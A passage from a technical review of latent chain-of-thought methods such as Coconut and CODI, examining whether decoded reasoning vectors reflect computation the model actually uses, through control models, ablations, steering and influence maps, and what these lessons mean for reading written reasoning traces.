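Pause tokens are learned filler, much like a row of dots. On ProsQA, Coconut keeps nearly all of its advantage over written steps without the vectors, so that advantage must come from gradually removing the written steps during training. On GSM8K, however, the vectors add ten points over pause tokens.

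Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, replaced this curriculum with a form of distillation in which one model is both teacher and student. As teacher, it reads a written solution before the answer. As student, it produces six vectors instead. Training makes the student's activations match the teacher's at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", in all M layers:

loss = (1/M) · Σ |h_teacher(ℓ) − h_student(ℓ)|, summed over layers ℓ

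The researchers left the last step out of the teacher's solutions because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. Including that step lowered CODI's accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 31.7%. The 43.7% is close to the 44.1% that GPT-2 reached with written steps. In Llama-3.2-1B, a larger model, accuracy was 55.6% with CODI and 61.6% with written steps.

### Patterns that look like reasoning

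Neither model turns its vectors into words, but a researcher can, either by multiplying a vector by W to see which tokens it would make most likely or by stopping the vectors early and making the model continue in text. Hao and colleagues used the second method on a ProsQA problem about someone called Alex. After one vector, the model spread its probability over the four categories directly linked to Alex, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which is reached through a different category, "grimpus". They interpret this as breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several paths open and gradually rules them out. However, language models routinely give some probability to several next words, so the spread could also be uncertainty.

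CODI's vectors seemed to contain arithmetic. In one problem, they decoded to 20, 7 and 27 before the model answered 9, with a meaningless vector after each number. When CODI answered correctly, the decoded tokens matched the written solution's intermediate results in 97.1% of problems with one such result, 83.9% with two and 75.0% with three. But when Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write only these intermediate results as text, its accuracy was 34.0%, almost ten points below CODI's. The vectors may therefore contribute more than the readable numbers, although the two models also learned differently.

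*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about such patterns: the vectors are compressed but faithful encodings of the reasoning steps. The researchers trained Coconut and CODI versions of models with up to 8 billion parameters, then compared the vectors for 1,000 GSM8K problems with the activations at the end of each written step. A linear mapping raised the cosine similarity between the two by 0.61. Decoding the vectors directly gave the right top token 38% of the time.

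These results show that the vectors resemble the written steps, but not that the model uses this resemblance. Each vector and its written step belong to the same problem, so they may match because both encode that problem's numbers. Comparing each vector with a different step of the same problem would have helped to rule this out. Chang and colleagues also trained a small network to give each successive vector a lower score, and the scores fell steadily in 99% of traces. They take this to indicate orderly progress towards a solution, but a network that had only learned to recognise each vector's position in the trace would do equally well.

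### The same patterns in control models

Aswal and colleagues tested whether latent reasoning produces these patterns. They trained GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B as Coconut and CODI models, and added two controls. One used pause tokens with Coconut's curriculum, so no vector was fed back. For the other, they trained a Coconut model but disrupted its curriculum by drawing 30% of the training from other stages.

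On ProsQA, the category favoured by GPT-2 trained as Coconut lay on a path to the right answer 64% of the time before any vectors and 93% after four, as the search account predicts. With pause tokens, the share rose from 65% to 97%, so the rise doesn't depend on feeding vectors back. In the model with the disrupted curriculum, the share fell from 91% to 71%, yet that model still solved 96% of the problems, so a model can do well even when the share falls.

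For arithmetic, they measured how often a position decoded to an intermediate result from the written solution. The figures below are for Llama.

| Training | Positions that decode to a result | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 30.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 30.2% | 44.6% |
| Pause tokens | 58.2% | 26.8% |
| Coconut | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Coconut, disrupted curriculum | 9.0% | 51.7% |

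The least decodable model was the most accurate, and CODI's positions were no more decodable than those of a model with no training for the task. In GPT-2, however, CODI's decoding rate was 41.5% and the untrained model's was close to zero, so decoding does sometimes detect an effect of training. But pause tokens had an even higher rate, 62.1%. The results also appeared out of order. In GPT-2, CODI's first position matched the first written step 63.9% of the time, but its fifth position matched the fifth step only 3.2% of the time.

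These controls show that the patterns are not evidence of one particular mechanism, but they don't rule out that the model uses the decoded values. A model with pause tokens may also compute intermediate results at those positions and use them, as the models tested by Brauer and colleagues did at filler dots.

### Removing and steering the vectors

To test whether the models needed their vectors, Aswal and colleagues removed them all and had the models answer directly. Each cell gives accuracy with the vectors or pause tokens, then without them.

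| Training | ProsQA, GPT-2 | GSM8K, GPT-2 | GSM8K, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0%, 97.8% | 35.7%, 7.7% | 33.2%, 12.1% |
| Coconut, disrupted curriculum | 96.0%, 91.8% | 30.8%, 39.1% | 51.7%, 49.4% |
| CODI | 80.0%, 80.0% | 41.8%, 25.6% | 44.6%, 23.5% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4%, 95.6% | 26.4%, 21.4% | 26.8%, 3.9% |

Without its vectors, Coconut did just as well on ProsQA, where they had seemed to show a search, but lost most of its accuracy on arithmetic. One GPT-2 model even improved without its vectors.

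A model that can answer without its vectors might still use them when they are present. To test this, Aswal and colleagues ran each model on a question with a different answer, replaced the activations at the vectors' positions with those from the original run, and measured how much of the original output returned. On ProsQA, none did. On GSM8K, restoring all the vectors in GPT-2's Coconut and CODI models worked better than restoring the question. The same was true of Llama's CODI model. In Llama's Coconut model, restoring the vectors had almost no effect, even though removing them had lowered accuracy by 21 points. That model may need the extra positions, or the format it was trained on, more than the vectors' values.

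Aswal and colleagues also looked for the directions in which small changes to a vector most affect the answer, and found few of them. For GPT-2's Coconut model, there were about 12 on ProsQA and about 127 on GSM8K, out of 768 dimensions. Deleting these directions lowered accuracy on GSM8K, while deleting random ones did not. On ProsQA, deleting them changed nothing, but amplifying them by up to 100 times changed answers more often than amplifying random ones. The researchers conclude that models depend on their vectors to varying degrees, rather than simply using or ignoring them. The GSM8K result supports this well, but the ProsQA result is weaker evidence because such extreme changes can activate a route that the model never normally uses.

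Chang and colleagues found that their models depended much less on the vectors. Removing them all changed only 10.7% of answers, and keeping just the first changed 8.7%. These results are hard to reconcile with their description of early vectors as critical. They also conflict with the large losses that Aswal and colleagues measured on arithmetic, perhaps because larger models can solve more of the problems directly.

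Chang and colleagues' evidence for steering comes from small edits to an early vector. Turning it towards a vector from a similar solved problem changed 21.5% of answers, and moving it in the direction that most favoured the correct answer changed 24.1%. But they report no random edits of the same size for comparison. In Aswal and colleagues' arithmetic tests, amplifying random directions changed answers about as often as amplifying the influential ones, so a changed answer doesn't by itself show that an edit affected a reasoning step. The edits that Chang and colleagues developed from these findings raised accuracy in every test they report, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points. The largest gain was about 24 more correct answers on the 1,319 GSM8K problems.

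Chang and colleagues also moved the whole set of vectors from one problem to another. This changed 2.5% of answers, and the effect was toward the first problem's answer 48.3% of the time, about what chance would give if both directions were equally likely. They nevertheless describe the effect as the transfer of a reasoning plan. Transplanting written traces had far more influence, changing 95.0% of answers.

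### Which vectors affect which

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, replaced one vector at a time with zeros and let the model continue. They studied Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3-4B. On GSM8K, zeroing a vector changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, it mostly changed less than 10%. Larger models were less sensitive. In several cases the middle vectors mattered most, which conflicts with the special role Chang and colleagues give to early vectors.

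To map how the vectors affect each other, Li and colleagues zeroed the vector at step t and read out the model's predictions for the correct answer at a later step s. The influence of t on s is the average KL divergence between the predictions without and with the change:

W(t, s) = average of D[p_s ‖ p_s after zeroing step t]

When written traces were divided into up to six steps, at least 60% of the influence went from one step to the next. In latent traces, much more of it skipped steps, and in Coconut it often went straight from an early vector to the last one. A latent trace can therefore have an order without each step building on the one before.

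The comparison with written traces may not be fair, though. For a written step, the researchers used the last layer's activation at the step's final token. A latent model takes that vector as its next input, so the whole network processes it. In an ordinary model, that vector only determines the next token, and later positions never attend to it. Changing the vector there might therefore have mostly local effects, even if the written steps depended on each other in complicated ways.

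Li and colleagues also tested when a model settles on an answer, using yes-or-no questions that it answered differently on different runs. They scored each step by the smaller of the two answers' probabilities, so a low score means that one answer dominates. The model's own predictions scored low from the start, whereas a probe's predictions from the vectors scored higher until the last step. Li and colleagues infer that the output leans towards an answer early, while the vectors keep the alternative available until late. But a probe that could not tell which answer was coming would also give both a probability near one half, so the late drop may only mark when the answer becomes easy for the probe to read.

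### What carries over to written traces

All three studies removed, replaced or transplanted states that nobody can read, and measured the effect on the answer. Researchers can run the same experiments on a written trace, whether or not its sentences make sense. If they find that a garbled passage affects the answer, they can investigate how, as Aswal and colleagues did with vectors.

Their controls also apply to text. Decoding a vector as "27" and reading "27" in a trace both suggest what a state contains, but neither shows that a later step uses the number. Aswal and colleagues make the same point in calling latent thoughts "hidden computation, not hidden explanation". Written traces make it more tempting to assume that the number is used, because the text needs no decoding. A comparable control would be a model that writes similar steps but was trained so that its answers can't depend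 on them. If a supposed sign of reasoning, such as an "aha", is just as common in that model, it isn't evidence that the steps produce the answer.

Text has one advantage in that researchers can read the value directly from a step such as "111 + 400 = 511." With vectors, they have to search for a mapping from vectors to values before testing it, and they may find a pattern that the search itself produced.
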